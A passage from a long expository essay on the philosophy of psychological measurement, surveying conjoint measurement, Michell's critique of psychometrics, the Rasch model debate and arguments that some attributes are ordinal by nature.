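| 1,000 | 20 | 5.7% | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 11.2% | 13.4% |
| 250 | 20 | 12.9% | 14.3% |
| 250 | 50 | 19.9% | 20.0% |

Even perfectly additive data produce violations, at a rate that depends on sample size and test length. A fixed limit such as 5% would therefore wrongly reject some additive data. Student and Read recommend fitting the Rasch model to the real data, simulating 100 new data sets from the fitted model, and checking whether the real violation rate is unusually high compared with the simulated rates. They found that this worked quite consistently with 1,000 people but had little power to detect violations with 250.

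A study of 250 people that finds no excess of violations is therefore weak evidence of additive structure. Large studies could provide better evidence, but few researchers attempt them. Of the 67 works that cited Domingue's article, Student and Read found only a handful that used his method.

### Trendler's objection

Conjoint measurement has had much less influence than its founders hoped. Heene (2013), in *Additive conjoint measurement and the resistance toward falsifiability in psychology*, describes decades of progress in the theory and its statistical methods that had very little effect on mainstream psychology. One explanation is that psychologists prefer not to risk finding out that their attributes are not quantitative. Another, which Günter Trendler argues for in *Conjoint measurement undone* (2019), is that the method cannot do what its supporters claim.

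Trendler starts from the classical view, which Campbell shared, that measurement must begin with physical addition. Supporters of conjoint measurement hold that an ordering is enough. Trendler replies that establishing an ordering still requires quantities we can already measure, because researchers cannot directly tell the magnitude of an attribute. Physicists can hold temperature constant or raise it in equal steps because they have thermometers, which convert temperature into something like the length of a column of mercury. Psychologists have nothing comparable for ability or motivation, and Trendler complains that they simply assume people can determine such magnitudes for themselves. He concludes that psychologists have never established an interval or ratio scale, by conjoint measurement or by any other means. The objection extends an argument from 2009, in which he doubted that psychologists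 could control their subject matter well enough to measure it.

In his statistics blog post *Controversies in the theory of measurement in mathematical psychology*, Gelman admitted that he could not follow all of this, but thought Trendler might have a point because the opposing arguments seemed weak.

David Krantz, one of the architects of the representational theory, and Thomas Wallsten disagreed strongly. They conceded that conjoint measurement had produced fewer scales than its supporters expected, but thought the expectation had been unreasonable. People measured lengths and weights for centuries before anybody stated the axioms. The axioms are meant to show what a successful measurement assumes, and researchers need not build their scales by following the proof. Axioms can also help when measurement goes wrong, because researchers can often see which one has failed. For example, if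 a person's ranking of combinations of money and free time changes with her health, the three do not contribute separately to what she values.

Krantz and Wallsten also said that interval and ratio scales are common in psychology. Some of their examples come from conjoint measurement, including work from 1979 on loudness in two ears. Their reply is weaker where the examples come from computer programs that search for the numbers that best fit a model. They acknowledged that such methods generally rely on additional assumptions, often unstated. A program that searches for the best additive numbers will find some even for the second listener's table, which no additive numbers fit. The search provides evidence of additive structure only if someone also checks how well the best numbers fit.

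Michell (2019), in *Conjoint measurement underdone*, answers more directly that Trendler confuses standard sequences, which people construct, with series of equal magnitudes, which exist in any quantitative attribute whether or not anyone has constructed them. Conjoint measurement presupposes only the series of equal magnitudes. When a mental test in effect uses people as measuring instruments, the one questionable assumption is that the attribute is quantitative, and Michell thinks conjoint measurement could test that assumption.

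Michell is right about what the theory requires. The first listener only said which of two combinations was louder. She never had to determine a magnitude of loudness or construct a series of equal steps, yet her answers could have violated double cancellation, as the second listener's did. So the test does not always need a quantitative indicator of the outcome.

But Trendler's practical worry still applies to ability. The test requires each row of the table to represent one level of a factor. An experimenter can play the same tone repeatedly, but a row of pupils who all scored 9 may contain people of different abilities. Their scores also come from the same answers that the test is supposed to examine. If the table fails the test, we cannot easily tell whether ability lacks additive structure or whether grouping pupils by score put people of different abilities in the same row. Michell's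 reply shows that the hypothesis is testable in principle, but Trendler questions whether psychologists can produce the conditions for a fair test.

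## Michell's critique of psychometrics and the reply from item response models

Psychometrics is the part of psychology that deals with constructing tests and questionnaires and interpreting their scores. Psychometricians have been able to use conjoint measurement to look for additive structure since 1964, but few have done so. In papers published between 1997 and 2008, Michell argued that the whole field depends on a hypothesis that its members have never seriously tested, and that they have hidden this failure even from themselves.

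### Michell's four premises

The argument has four premises:

1. Measuring an attribute means estimating the ratio of one magnitude to another, so it is possible only if the attribute is quantitative.
2. Whether an attribute is quantitative is an empirical question, and the answer could be no.
3. Psychometricians assume that abilities, personality traits and attitudes are quantitative, and have never seriously tested this.
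4. They do not acknowledge the omission, and their definition of measurement hides it.

Michell concludes that nobody is yet entitled to say that psychological tests measure anything.

The claims about what measurement requires follow logically from the definition of measurement in terms of ratios, and from the fact that nothing in the idea of an ability guarantees additive structure. But somebody could reject the definition. Shalizi finds it too narrow in *Measurement in Psychology*, a 2018 review of Michell's book of the same name. A position in space takes three numbers, and rotations about different axes do not add, because the result depends on which comes first. Sequencing a genome also looks like measurement, though it produces only a string of letters. Shalizi would count as measurement any mathematical description that preserves the structure of the attribute. But he agrees that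 this broader definition would not help psychologists, because they have claimed that intelligence and narcissism are each magnitudes on a single dimension.

Psychologists' theories also logically require attributes to be quantitative, whether or not psychologists notice it. In 1904, the British psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that performance on a task depends on a person's general ability combined with an ability specific to that task. Adding two abilities makes sense only if abilities come in amounts. Modern *factor analysis*, which explains the scores on many tests by a few underlying abilities or traits, relies on the same kind of sum.

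By contrast, the claim that psychometricians have never tested the hypothesis is historical. Michell (2000), in *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics*, supports it by pointing to the field's journals, courses and textbooks, which contained little or nothing on how to test for quantity. The claim seems right about the field in general but too strong about everyone in it. In 1979, Perline, Wright and Wainer checked the parole data for additivity and reported in *Applied Psychological Measurement*, one of the two journals Michell names, that the data failed.

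Michell's evidence that psychometricians hide the omission is the popularity of Stevens's definition of measurement, under which anyone can measure an attribute just by writing a scoring rule. In the psychology library of a European university, he found 44 books, published from the 1950s to the 1990s, that defined measurement. Of these, 39 gave a definition of Stevens's form, and none gave one resembling the traditional definition in terms of ratios.

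### From order to quantity

Michell calls the inference from order to quantity the *psychometricians' fallacy*. If order guaranteed quantity, psychometricians would have nothing to test, because hardly anyone doubts that some pupils are abler than others. Gustav Fechner, the German scientist who founded the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli, made a similar mistake even though he had some evidence about the sizes of steps. He found series of stimuli in which each was just noticeably stronger than the one before, and he took every such step to be one unit of sensation, so that two steps made a difference twice as large as one.

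Michell objects that equal steps are not enough to show that an attribute is quantitative. Suppose the step from sensation *a* to sensation *b* equals the step from *b* to *c*. The step from *a* to *c* is twice as large as either only if differences between sensations add up, and that is what has to be shown. Fechner thought it was true by definition, but a league table shows why it is not. Neighbouring teams are always one place apart, yet the gap in quality between the first and third teams need not be twice the gap between the first and second.

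### What makes a science pathological

Michell calls a science pathological when its members accept a hypothesis without seriously testing it and also ignore or disguise the fact that they have not tested it. Scientists often accept untested hypotheses, and he does not consider this pathological in itself. They may not have realised that the question is empirical, or may not know how to answer it. The second failure is more serious because it keeps the first from being corrected. Michell compares somebody who wrongly thinks she had breakfast, and corrects herself when asked, with a patient whose brain damage causes false memories and also prevents him from correcting them.

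Michell also borrows the philosopher Susan Haack's analogy between science and crosswords. People solving a crossword rely on long entries they have already filled in, but change one if it doesn't fit the clues. In Michell's version, psychometricians have written "quantitative" in the first space with twelve squares and pasted their own clue over the original.

Michell attributes psychometricians' blindness to two kinds of interest, not to lying. One is ideological. In the seventeenth century, René Descartes held that physical things are essentially quantitative and minds are not, which Michell says kept psychology out of science for 200 years. Claiming to measure the mind was a way back into science. The claim also suited the belief, which Michell calls Pythagoreanism, that everything in nature is quantitative. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike wrote in 1918 that "whatever exists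 at all exists in some amount". His former student Truman Kelley wrote in 1929 that "our mental tests measure something, we may or may not care what".

The other kind of interest is economic. Mental testing had become an industry in the United States by 1922, when three million children a year took tests. After the Second World War, psychologists also had to compete for government research grants, and Michell thinks they imitated the methods of the established quantitative sciences to look more rigorous than they were.

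This part of the argument is also historical, and it is the weakest. Michell shows that psychologists stood to gain from claiming to measure, but not that this is why they failed to test the claim. In 1997 he was more cautious about Spearman's desire for practical results, saying only that a causal connection "cannot be ruled out". In 1992 the psychologist Norman Cliff offered a more mundane explanation for why his colleagues ignored conjoint measurement: the mathematics was hard, nobody had shown that it produced striking empirical results, and it did not handle error well. The philosopher Elina Vessonen observes that advocates of the representational theory and of psychometrics hardly talk to each other, which would also slow the spread of an awkward idea.

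Psychometricians' motives matter less than the tone of Michell's argument suggests. They have no bearing on whether ability is quantitative, and good motives are no substitute for testing whether it is. Michell says that psychometricians would no longer be guilty of pathology if they admitted that they were assuming quantity provisionally and that somebody should investigate the assumption. This admission would make the field more honest, but it would give us no more reason to treat a difference of ten points as a definite amount of ability.

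### Why classical test theory gives no evidence

In the best-known reply, *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004) first concede that Michell is right about *classical test theory*, the older of the two main approaches to test scores.

In classical test theory, a person's observed score *X* is the sum of a true score *T* and an error *E*:

*X* = *T* + *E*.

A test taker's true score is the average she would get if she took the same test infinitely many times, with each attempt independent of the others. Nobody can do this, because people get tired and remember the questions, so the true score comes from a thought experiment. The error is the observed score minus the true score.

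As Borsboom and Mellenbergh point out, we can carry out this thought experiment for any test, so the theory places no restriction on the data. If a school added each pupil's spelling mark to her shoe size, the totals would have true scores and errors in the same sense. The equation is linear because of how the theory defines its terms, and no experiment has shown that anything psychological is linear.

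A true score on an ordinary test is a quantity, since it is an average number of correct answers. But classical test theory gives no way to tell whether equal differences in true score reflect equal differences in ability.

Borsboom and Mellenbergh extend this concession to the common practice of adding up questionnaire answers and calling the total a measurement. Borsboom (2006) later complained that serious psychometric modelling is rare in research on personality, attitudes and intelligence, and that psychometrics has hardly entered mainstream psychological testing. Borsboom and Mellenbergh's defence therefore covers methods that specialists use, but Michell's criticism still applies to many of the scores that psychologists publish.

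### The Rasch model

The defence concerns *item response models*. These models give the probability of each answer to a question, or item, as a function of a *latent trait*, an unobserved attribute such as ability that is supposed to explain people's answers. In the simplest of them, the Rasch model, the probability that a person with ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty β is

*P* = *e*^(θ − β) / (1 + *e*^(θ − β)),

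where *e* is about 2.718. Only the difference between ability and difficulty matters. If they are equal, the probability is one half.

We can also write the model with ratios. Let *A* = *e*^θ and *D* = *e*^β. Then *e*^(θ − β) = *A*/*D*, and the formula becomes

*P* = *A* / (*A* + *D*).

Suppose Clara has an ability of 6 on this second scale, David has an ability of 2, and a question has a difficulty of 2. Clara's chance of answering correctly is 6/8, or 75%, and David's is 2/4, or 50%. On the first scale, Clara's ability is about 1.79 and the difficulty is about 0.69. The difference is about 1.10, for which the first formula also gives Clara a 75% chance.

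On a harder question, with a difficulty of 6, Clara's chance falls to 50% and David's to 25%. Her odds of success are three times his on both questions. They are 3 to 1 on the easier question, where his are 1 to 1, and 1 to 1 on the harder one, where his are 1 to 3. According to the model, the same ratio holds for every question, which gives meaning to the claim that Clara has three times David's ability.

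Borsboom and Mellenbergh describe the Rasch model as a probabilistic version of conjoint measurement because the person and the question contribute separately. They thought Michell had overlooked the connection, but *Validity and assessment* quotes a 2003 passage in which he had granted that the model is "amenable to the application of conjoint measurement".

One difficulty with treating the Rasch model as conjoint measurement is that its probabilities are not observed. In the headphone experiments, listeners said which of two combinations was louder, whereas a test records only right and wrong answers, not a probability of 75%. Andrew Kyngdon therefore argued that the Rasch model does not represent an empirical structure. Borsboom and Zand Scholten replied in *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics* (2008) that this depends on what one accepts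 as an empirical structure, which philosophers have not settled. They agreed that fitting a Rasch model does not automatically produce a conjoint representation, but thought that it could in principle.

This answers Kyngdon well enough. Scientists estimate unobserved probabilities all the time, and Michell, who accepts indirect evidence that temperature is quantitative, could hardly object. But this answer gives up the quickest reply to Michell. If a well-fitting Rasch model is not automatically a case of conjoint measurement, someone still has to check whether the probabilities behave as additive structure requires.

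### Testing several assumptions at once

Borsboom and Mellenbergh argue mainly that researchers do test whether a trait is quantitative, because they routinely compare item response models with data and often reject them. They accept that such a test does not isolate this hypothesis. A model may fail because the questions draw on more than one trait, or because the curve relating ability to success has the wrong shape. But the same is true throughout science. The physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine argued that a hypothesis yields predictions only in combination with others, so when a prediction fails, logic alone does not tell us which hypothesis to reject.

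Michell (2004), in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, replied that his critics had misread Duhem. A scientist who is already confident of the other assumptions can test the remaining one, and will reject it if the prediction fails. So we should ask whether psychometricians have ever been prepared to reject the assumption that a trait is quantitative. Michell examined six textbooks' explanations of why a model might not fit. They mentioned that the questions might depend on several traits, that some might separate people more sharply than others, and that answers might influence one another. None mentioned that the trait might not be quantitative, or even listed its being quantitative among the model's assumptions.

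Borsboom and Mellenbergh are right that the assumption of quantity is still tested when it is tested jointly with other assumptions. But if researchers respond to every failure by adding a second trait or a more flexible curve, they keep that assumption in each new model, and no result will ever count against it. This criticism concerns how people use the models, and Michell stresses that he was always criticizing psychometricians, not their equations.

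Borsboom and Mellenbergh also argue that Michell is inconsistent. Like them, he believes that attributes exist independently of our measurements. But on that view, a quantitative trait could exist even if the Rasch model were false. One question might be easier than another for most people but harder for the most intelligent, if its wording leads them to look for a more complicated answer than the tester intended. Double cancellation could then fail even though intelligence was a quantity. They think it extremely unlikely that any set of real questions would fit the additive pattern perfectly.

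This is correct, as the example of the cylinders showed, but it is not evidence that ability is quantitative. Borsboom and Mellenbergh say that measurement means finding a person's position on an attribute that exists independently of the test. But people can have positions on an attribute that is only ordinal, just as minerals have places on the Mohs scale. So even if Borsboom and Mellenbergh are entitled to call this "measurement", they still need some other reason to believe that ability comes in amounts.

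### What a good fit shows

Michell argues that even when data fit the Rasch model, the fit is weak evidence of additive structure, partly because researchers usually start with a large pool of questions and discard those that fit badly. Dropping item 4 or item 5 from the parole checklist, for example, would remove the conflict between them without changing anything about the parolees. Michell says that with enough effort, we could construct a test to fit any model.

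Some supporters of the Rasch model defend discarding questions that do not fit it. Linacre and Fisher, in *Harvey Goldstein's Objections to Rasch Measurement*, compare a model that accepts any kind of data with a language that permits ungrammatical sentences. They have a point, because makers of instruments also discard bad materials. Water, for example, makes a poor thermometer because it contracts as it warms from 0 to 4 °C. But physicists can explain this contraction, and they have other evidence about temperature. If the only reason for discarding a question is that it does not fit, the fit of the remaining questions reveals little about ability. Linacre adds that the values the Rasch model assigns are demonstrably additive. This is true, but additivity is a property of the model, and it remains to be shown that ability is additive too.

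Michell's other reason is that a model may fit when no quantity exists, for which he cites a 1978 paper by R. Wood. Coin tosses are an example. If every "person" has an ability equal to the difficulty of every "question", the Rasch model predicts a 50% success rate throughout, which is what fair coins produce. This case is less worrying than it sounds, because the model would also assign everyone the same ability.

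In a more awkward case, some pupils know a rule and the rest do not, and the attribute consists only of that difference. Pupils who know the rule answer one question correctly 75% of the time and another 50% of the time, because they make slips. The others guess, and are right 50% and 25% of the time. These are the same chances that Clara and David had, so the Rasch model fits perfectly and assigns pupils who know the rule three times the ability of those who do not. But knowing the rule is not three times as much of anything as not knowing it. A researcher could build a long test of this kind by keeping only the questions on which knowing the rule triples the odds of a correct answer.

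Such a fit is less likely to arise by accident when people differ in many degrees, because the same ratios of odds must then hold between every pair of degrees. A good fit across many levels of ability, on questions that nobody had selected for fitting, would therefore be much better evidence.

Michell's examples are less decisive than he suggests. He points out that some questions based on Jean Piaget's theory of child development fit the Rasch model, although the theory only puts stages of thinking in order. But a theory can order stages without implying that the attribute has no amounts. The examples show a different problem, which is that researchers can obtain a good fit without any theory of what an amount of the attribute would be.

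The psychologist Susan Embretson, whom Michell quotes, defends item response models on more practical grounds. She argues that when the Rasch model fits, equal steps on its scale correspond to the same change in the odds of solving a question. This is true and can help predict how many questions a pupil will answer correctly, but it leaves open whether each step is also a definite amount of ability.

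### The comparisons that matter

Michell explains where better evidence would have to come from. In the ratio form of the Rasch model, the chance of success rises with *A*/*D*, the person's ability divided by the item's difficulty, so comparing two chances means comparing two ratios. As with the lengths of rods, we can settle some of these comparisons from order alone.

Suppose Clara still has an ability of 6 and Emma has an ability of 4. If Clara gets a question of difficulty 3 and Emma gets one of difficulty 5, we can predict from order alone that Clara has the better chance, because she has more ability and an easier question. If they swap questions, we have to compare 6/5 with 4/3, one of the comparisons that order leaves open. Clara's chance is now 6/11, or 54.5%, and Emma's is 4/7, or 57.1%, because Emma's easier question more than makes up for her lower ability.

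The informative comparisons are therefore those between an abler person on a harder question and a less able person on an easier one. A single comparison of this kind cannot refute additivity, because additivity allows either result, but several together can be inconsistent with any additive assignment of numbers. If we arrange questions from hardest to easiest, all three comparisons in double cancellation are of this kind. Michell warns against counting the other comparisons as successes, since they would come out right even if ability were merely ordinal. An overall index of fit does not separate the two kinds.

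Such tests may need a great deal of data. Researchers would need about 3,000 people at each level of ability to detect the difference between Clara's 54.5% and Emma's 57.1% with reasonable confidence. They could choose comparisons with a larger predicted difference, but the calculation helps explain why samples of 250 reveal so little.

Graves (2003), in *In Pursuit of Rasch Measurement*, argues that with enough test-takers, any real test would fail the cancellation conditions, because every question depends at least slightly on more than one trait. He concludes that if we can call an attribute quantitative only when the data satisfy every condition, nobody could ever show that any psychological attribute is measurable.

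One of the two responses Graves suggests is to accept a fit that is good enough for practical purposes, as engineers do when they use Newton's mechanics to build bridges. This seems reasonable as a rule for judging data. If a small influence from a second trait causes the violations, ability could still be exactly quantitative. Researchers would have to show that the violations are small and that an ordinal trait would have produced larger ones.

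The other response is to treat ability as an idealised variable in the model, much as a physicist might model a vibrating piano string as a pure wave. The variable is then quantitative by stipulation, and data can show only how useful it is. Someone who says this openly is not practising pathological science by Michell's definition, but she also no longer claims that pupils' abilities come in amounts.

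### The paradox of error

Item response models include chance because real answers are irregular. A deterministic alternative is the *Guttman scale*, named after the sociologist Louis Guttman, on which a person answers a question correctly if and only if her ability is at least as great as the question's difficulty. With three questions, only four patterns of answers are possible.

| Pupil | Easy question | Medium question | Hard question | Score |
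|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Sam | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 1 |
| Tara | Right | Right | Wrong | 2 |
| Umar | Right | Right | Right | 3 |

On most tests, some pupils get a hard question right and an easier one wrong. Michell notes that such patterns of answers, like the lists of activities that elderly people can manage, give only a partial order. On a Guttman scale, where such patterns do not occur, the order is complete, but the scale still only ranks people. Tara, for example, is more able than Sam because she could answer a question that he could not. Adding more questions would rank people more finely but would not show the distances between them.

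The Rasch model turns into a Guttman scale as error disappears. To explain why, Michell uses a description by the psychologist J. P. Sutcliffe. Each time somebody attempts a question, a random error raises or lowers her ability for that occasion, and she succeeds if the result reaches the question's difficulty. The Rasch model follows if these errors have a certain bell-shaped distribution, called the logistic distribution. If we make every error *k* times smaller, the probability of success becomes

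*P* = *e*^(*k*(θ − β)) / (1 + *e*^(*k*(θ − β))).

The table gives this probability for three people whose abilities exceed the difficulty of a question by 0.5, 1 and 2.

| Size of errors | 0.5 above | 1 above | 2 above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full size (*k* = 1) | 62% | 73% | 88% |
| One fifth (*k* = 5) | 92% | 99% | 100% |
| One twentieth (*k* = 20) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When errors are full size, the three people have different chances of success, and we can use the model to infer the distances between their abilities from those chances. If the errors shrink to a twentieth of that size, all three almost always succeed, and we can no longer tell them apart by their answers.

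Michell finds this paradoxical. Better observation normally makes measurement more precise, but here it would replace a measurement with only a ranking. He imagines astronomers who think they see planets around a distant star through a haze. If the haze cleared and the planets vanished, the astronomers would conclude that the haze had created them. He argues that we likewise need additional evidence for quantitative relationships that would disappear along with the error.

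The analogy is misleading, however, because noise can carry information about a real quantity. If a platform has a light that comes on when the load exceeds 50 kg, the light will stay off when we put boxes of 48 kg and 49 kg on it in turn. But if the platform shakes, so that the load it registers varies at random by a kilogram or two, the light will come on more often for the heavier box. If we know how the shaking varies, we can estimate both weights from how often the light comes on. Stopping the shaking would lose this information but would not show that weight is merely ordinal. Likewise, a test without error gives only a yes or no to each question, whereas a clearer sky gives astronomers more detail.

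Michell has a stronger point when he asks how we know what the error is like. We could check the platform against an ordinary balance, but psychometricians assume the distribution of errors. He complains that they derive what they most want to know from what they know least about. What they treat as random error may not be error. A pupil who misses an easy question but answers a harder one may lack one skill and have another. Michell points out that any data that fit a probabilistic model will also fit a deterministic one with enough dimensions.

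But some of the quantitative information does not depend on the assumed shape of the errors. For any single question, we could stretch or compress the scale of ability until the curve relating ability to success was logistic, so finding that shape for one question would not be evidence that ability is quantitative. For many questions, however, there may be no single scale on which the curves all have the same shape and differ only in position. The cancellation conditions test whether such a scale exists without assuming that the shape is logistic, and Michell accepts that if they hold, the answers provide more than an order. He still regards this as second best, because the evidence of quantity comes from the structure of error and not from a theory of the ability itself.

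Klaas Sijtsma, a Dutch psychometrician, argued in 2012 that the paradox does not exist, and Stephen Humphry replied that it could arise if a testing procedure were precise enough. Sijtsma and Emons then said, in *Separating models, ideas, and data to avoid a paradox*, that the debate mixes up the properties of formal models, ideas about what people do when they answer questions, and the data they produce. The distinction is helpful because the mathematical fact that one formula turns into another as *k* grows is a prediction about better tests only if outside disturbances, such as noise or tiredness, cause the randomness. If answering a question is partly random in itself, no improvement in testing conditions would produce a Guttman scale. But the distinction does not meet Michell's demand for evidence, which applies to imperfect tests as much as to perfect ones.

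According to the online textbook *Measurement Theory*, Sijtsma also objected that taking conjoint measurement seriously would bring psychological research to a halt. The textbook asks what would be wrong with a pause if it improved the research. Even if testing a hypothesis would halt research, that is not evidence that the hypothesis is true.

Psychometricians who want to claim less can use *nonparametric* item response models, which the Dutch researcher Robert Mokken developed in the 1970s. These models require only that the chance of success rises with the trait and that the curves for different questions do not cross. They rank people without assigning distances between them. *Advances in nonparametric item response theory for scale construction in quality-of-life research* (Sijtsma and van der Ark, 2021) introduces them to researchers who study health and wellbeing. For many purposes,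 a test only needs to provide a ranking. But Michell notes that even the people who use these models usually take the trait itself to be quantitative and think that only their information about it is ordinal.

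## Whether an attribute can be ordinal by nature

A psychometrician might believe that ability comes in amounts but that tests only rank people, as a marathon's finishing order ranks runners without giving their times. The winner beat the runner-up by a definite number of seconds, which a stopwatch would have shown. But perhaps there are no such definite differences in ability for any instrument to find. In 1921 the American psychologist Edwin Boring named this kind of argument the *quantity objection*. It holds that we cannot measure an attribute quantitatively because the attribute itself is not quantitative.

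### Unknown distances and absent distances

The usual description of ordinal scales fits a quantity that we have measured badly, and does not explain what a merely ordinal attribute would be like. Writers on measurement often introduce these scales with examples like the marathon, and say that the scale gives the order but that we do not know the distances. As Larroulet Philippi objected to the example of the inauguration crowds, saying that we do not know the distances implies that they exist, and in a merely ordinal attribute they would not.

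The formal definition of a complete order does not help either, since lengths satisfy it too. We need an explanation of how things could differ in degree without differing by some amount.

Ordinary language makes it hard to imagine an attribute that is ordinal by nature. David Hume warned that we commonly use "distance" as a metaphor for a great difference in degree, and then easily confuse the two ideas. *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders* (Michell, 2012) attributes this confusion to people who insist that every ordered attribute is quantitative. In 1941 the philosopher Curt Ducasse made the weaker claim that if something admits of more and less, we can never know that it is unmeasurable by nature. If he was right, we could discover that a ranked attribute is quantitative but never that it isn't, and nobody could refute a claim to have measured one.

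Michell answers Ducasse with an example from Kant. In the series *human*, *primate*, *mammal*, *vertebrate*, *animal*, each concept is more specific than the next, because being human includes being a primate, being a primate includes being a mammal, and so on. But whatever distinguishes humans from other primates neither includes nor falls within whatever distinguishes primates from other mammals. Inclusion therefore orders the concepts but not the differences between them, and there seems to be no answer to how much more specific *human* is than *primate*.

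### The objection to Fechner

Boring had in mind the nineteenth-century critics of Gustav Fechner. Fechner claimed to measure the intensity of sensations by adding up just noticeable steps, and he defended this method to the end of his life. In *My own viewpoint on mental measurement (1887)*, translated as Fechner (1987), he held that all measurement, mental or physical, rests on the principle that *n* magnitudes judged equal can be added to give a sum *n* times as large as each. He applied this principle to sensations and concluded that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus, so that every doubling of the stimulus adds the same amount of sensation.

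The French mathematician Jules Tannery objected in 1875 that sensations cannot be added in this way because what we add is not always the same kind of thing. A metre is the same length whether we add it to ten metres or to a hundred. But if we hold an object while it gets hotter, the feeling of warmth eventually turns into pain, which is a different kind of sensation. Tannery thought the same was true, to a lesser degree, of all the sensations in between.

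Johannes von Kries found it "simply unfathomable" what it could mean for one pain to be exactly ten times as strong as another. He compared Fechner's followers to people trying to work out which length equals one second. If such people insisted the task was difficult but possible in principle, he could only ask them to think again about lengths and times. He was confident that anyone who reflected impartially on sensations would agree with him.

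Boring, who did not accept the objection, summarised it as the claim that a strong sensation does not contain weaker ones in the way that a heavy weight may be made up of lighter ones. Larroulet Philippi thinks this summary runs together several arguments, and he separates four of them:

- *Extensiveness*: sensation is not quantitative because an object does not inherit its degree of a quantitative attribute from anything but its parts, and sensations have no such parts.
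- *Conceivability*: sensation is not quantitative because we cannot conceive of its degrees as sums of one another.
- *Homogeneity*: sensation is not quantitative because its degrees differ in kind, whereas the degrees of a quantity differ only in amount.
- *Diverse causal bases*: the degrees of sensation differ in kind because different bodily processes produce them.

Boring's summary is a version of the argument from extensiveness. It fails because temperature and density are quantities although neither is extensive.

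Tannery relied on differences in causal basis when he said that warmth and pain involve entirely different nerves. Larroulet Philippi replies that many attributes have more than one basis. One animal may be fitter than another because it has longer legs, and a third may be fitter because it has better sight, but it would be odd to conclude from this alone that fitness does not come in amounts. Speed is an even clearer case, because it is a quantity even though a hybrid car may produce low speeds with its battery and high speeds with its petrol engine.

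The argument from conceivability depends on who is doing the conceiving. Fechner evidently did conceive of sensations as amounts, so to refute him von Kries needed to give a reason why nobody should, not just report that he himself did not. The history of temperature is also a reason for caution, because medieval scholars found it just as hard to see how one heat could be the sum of others.

The argument from homogeneity is better, because increments of different kinds would be hard to compare, let alone add. But no one, including Tannery, had said exactly what homogeneity is. He first treated it as something an attribute either has or lacks, then said that neighbouring sensations lack it to a lesser degree. He did not explain how much of a lack would rule out addition.

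It can also be hard to separate an attribute from what accompanies it. As water warms, it changes from ice to liquid to steam. These states differ in kind, but Michell points out that the temperatures do not, because whether something melts or boils also depends on what it is made of. The pain in Tannery's example might similarly accompany the feeling of warmth at high intensities, while the intensity itself keeps increasing quantitatively. Or the pain might be part of what a more intense sensation is. We could not decide between these by introspection alone, and would need an account of what intensity of sensation is.

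### Michell's argument from steps that differ in kind

Alfred Binet, who built the first intelligence scale with Théodore Simon, did not think the scale measured intelligence. He wrote that intellectual qualities form "a hierarchy among diverse intelligences". Lewis Terman, who adapted the scale for use in America, underlined the phrase in his copy and wrote "meaning?" beside it. Michell interprets Binet as saying that the intellectual states behind people's answers can be ranked but differ in kind. He calls an attribute with this structure a *heterogeneous order*.

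The idea of an attribute that is ordinal by nature looks contradictory, because if its degrees differ in kind, it is hard to see how one could be greater than another. The French philosopher Henri Bergson concluded that it could not. He thought that a greater degree must contain the lesser ones, as a large space contains a small one, so any ordered attribute would be quantitative. Since he denied that sensations are quantitative, he had to deny that they have any real order.

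Michell avoids this conclusion by distinguishing homogeneous degrees from homogeneous differences between degrees. Lengths have both. One, two and four centimetres are all lengths, and the differences between one and two centimetres and between two and four vary only in size. In a heterogeneous order, we can rank the degrees because they all belong to a single attribute, but we cannot compare the differences between them, because those differences are of different kinds.

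His main example, in another 2012 article, is the functional independence of elderly people. The form he discusses lists twelve everyday activities, starting with climbing stairs, getting into a bathtub and bathing, and ending with bowel control. People typically lose these abilities in roughly that order. Suppose Grace can do everything on the list, Henry can do everything except climb stairs, and Iris can neither climb stairs nor get into a bathtub. Each can do everything the next can and more, so Grace is the most independent and Iris the least.

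Grace can climb stairs but Henry cannot, and Henry can get into a bathtub but Iris cannot. Michell holds that these differences, and the difference made by being able to bathe, are of different kinds, and that none is greater than or equal to another. A better form would not change this, because it would record the same differences. He asks what losing independence could be, other than losing the ability to do some particular thing, and concludes that functional independence is merely ordinal.

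The argument can be put in four steps:

1. If an attribute is quantitative, the differences between its degrees are greater than, less than or equal to one another.
2. Differences of different kinds do not stand in these relations.
3. The differences between degrees of functional independence are differences of different kinds.
4. So functional independence is not quantitative.

The first step follows from what a quantity is, but the second is less secure. Suppose one shopping basket contains bread, another contains bread and milk, and a third contains bread, milk and apples. The baskets have an order, because each contains everything in the one before, but this order doesn't involve amounts. The baskets also have weights, and the milk may weigh more than the apples even though they are different kinds of thing. So differences in kind can't be compared only if they have nothing like weight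 by which to compare them. The argument therefore depends on whether "functional independence" refers to a collection of abilities or to something about that collection that comes in amounts, as weight does.

Michell extends the argument to abilities in general. Each question on a mathematics test corresponds to the degree of ability needed to answer it. To add 7 and 5, a pupil needs to know some number facts. To add 1/2 and 1/3, she also has to find a common denominator. To solve *x*² − 5*x* + 6 = 0, she needs algebra as well. Each question is harder than the one before, but the skill added by the second question is different from the skill added by the third. If mathematical ability consists of such skills, the differences between its degrees have no relative size.

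Michell thinks that if ability is merely ordinal, the best description of a pupil would be a list of what she knows and can do, and a score of 20 out of 30 would be a poor substitute. Teaching that helps pupils at one level might also do nothing for pupils at another, because they lack different things. That is plausible, but it would not show that ability is merely ordinal, because the same change in a quantity can have different effects at different levels. For example, one degree of warming melts ice at 0 °C but has little visible effect on water at 20 °C.

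### Three objections

Larroulet Philippi makes three objections to this argument. One is that not every quantity is like a stuff, so it doesn't matter if, as Michell remarks, there is "no homogeneous stuff, independence" that people have in various amounts. Temperature is a quantity. Many early scientists thought of heat as a fluid, and on that view a hot body contains more of something, but physicists now understand temperature differently, for example in terms of the average kinetic energy of particles. Gravitational force is also a quantity, and physicists have never thought of it as a stuff.

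This is right, but Michell doesn't need the word "stuff". He could still ask what Grace has more of, and nobody can answer him just by listing quantities that are not fluids.

Larroulet Philippi also argues that functional independence, as Michell defines it, is not even ordinal, because the definition leaves pairs like Ann and Bert unranked. Pupils learn mathematics in different orders too, so some pairs of pupils may be unranked in the same way. Even perfect observation would not rank these pairs, because the abilities themselves are not fully ordered.

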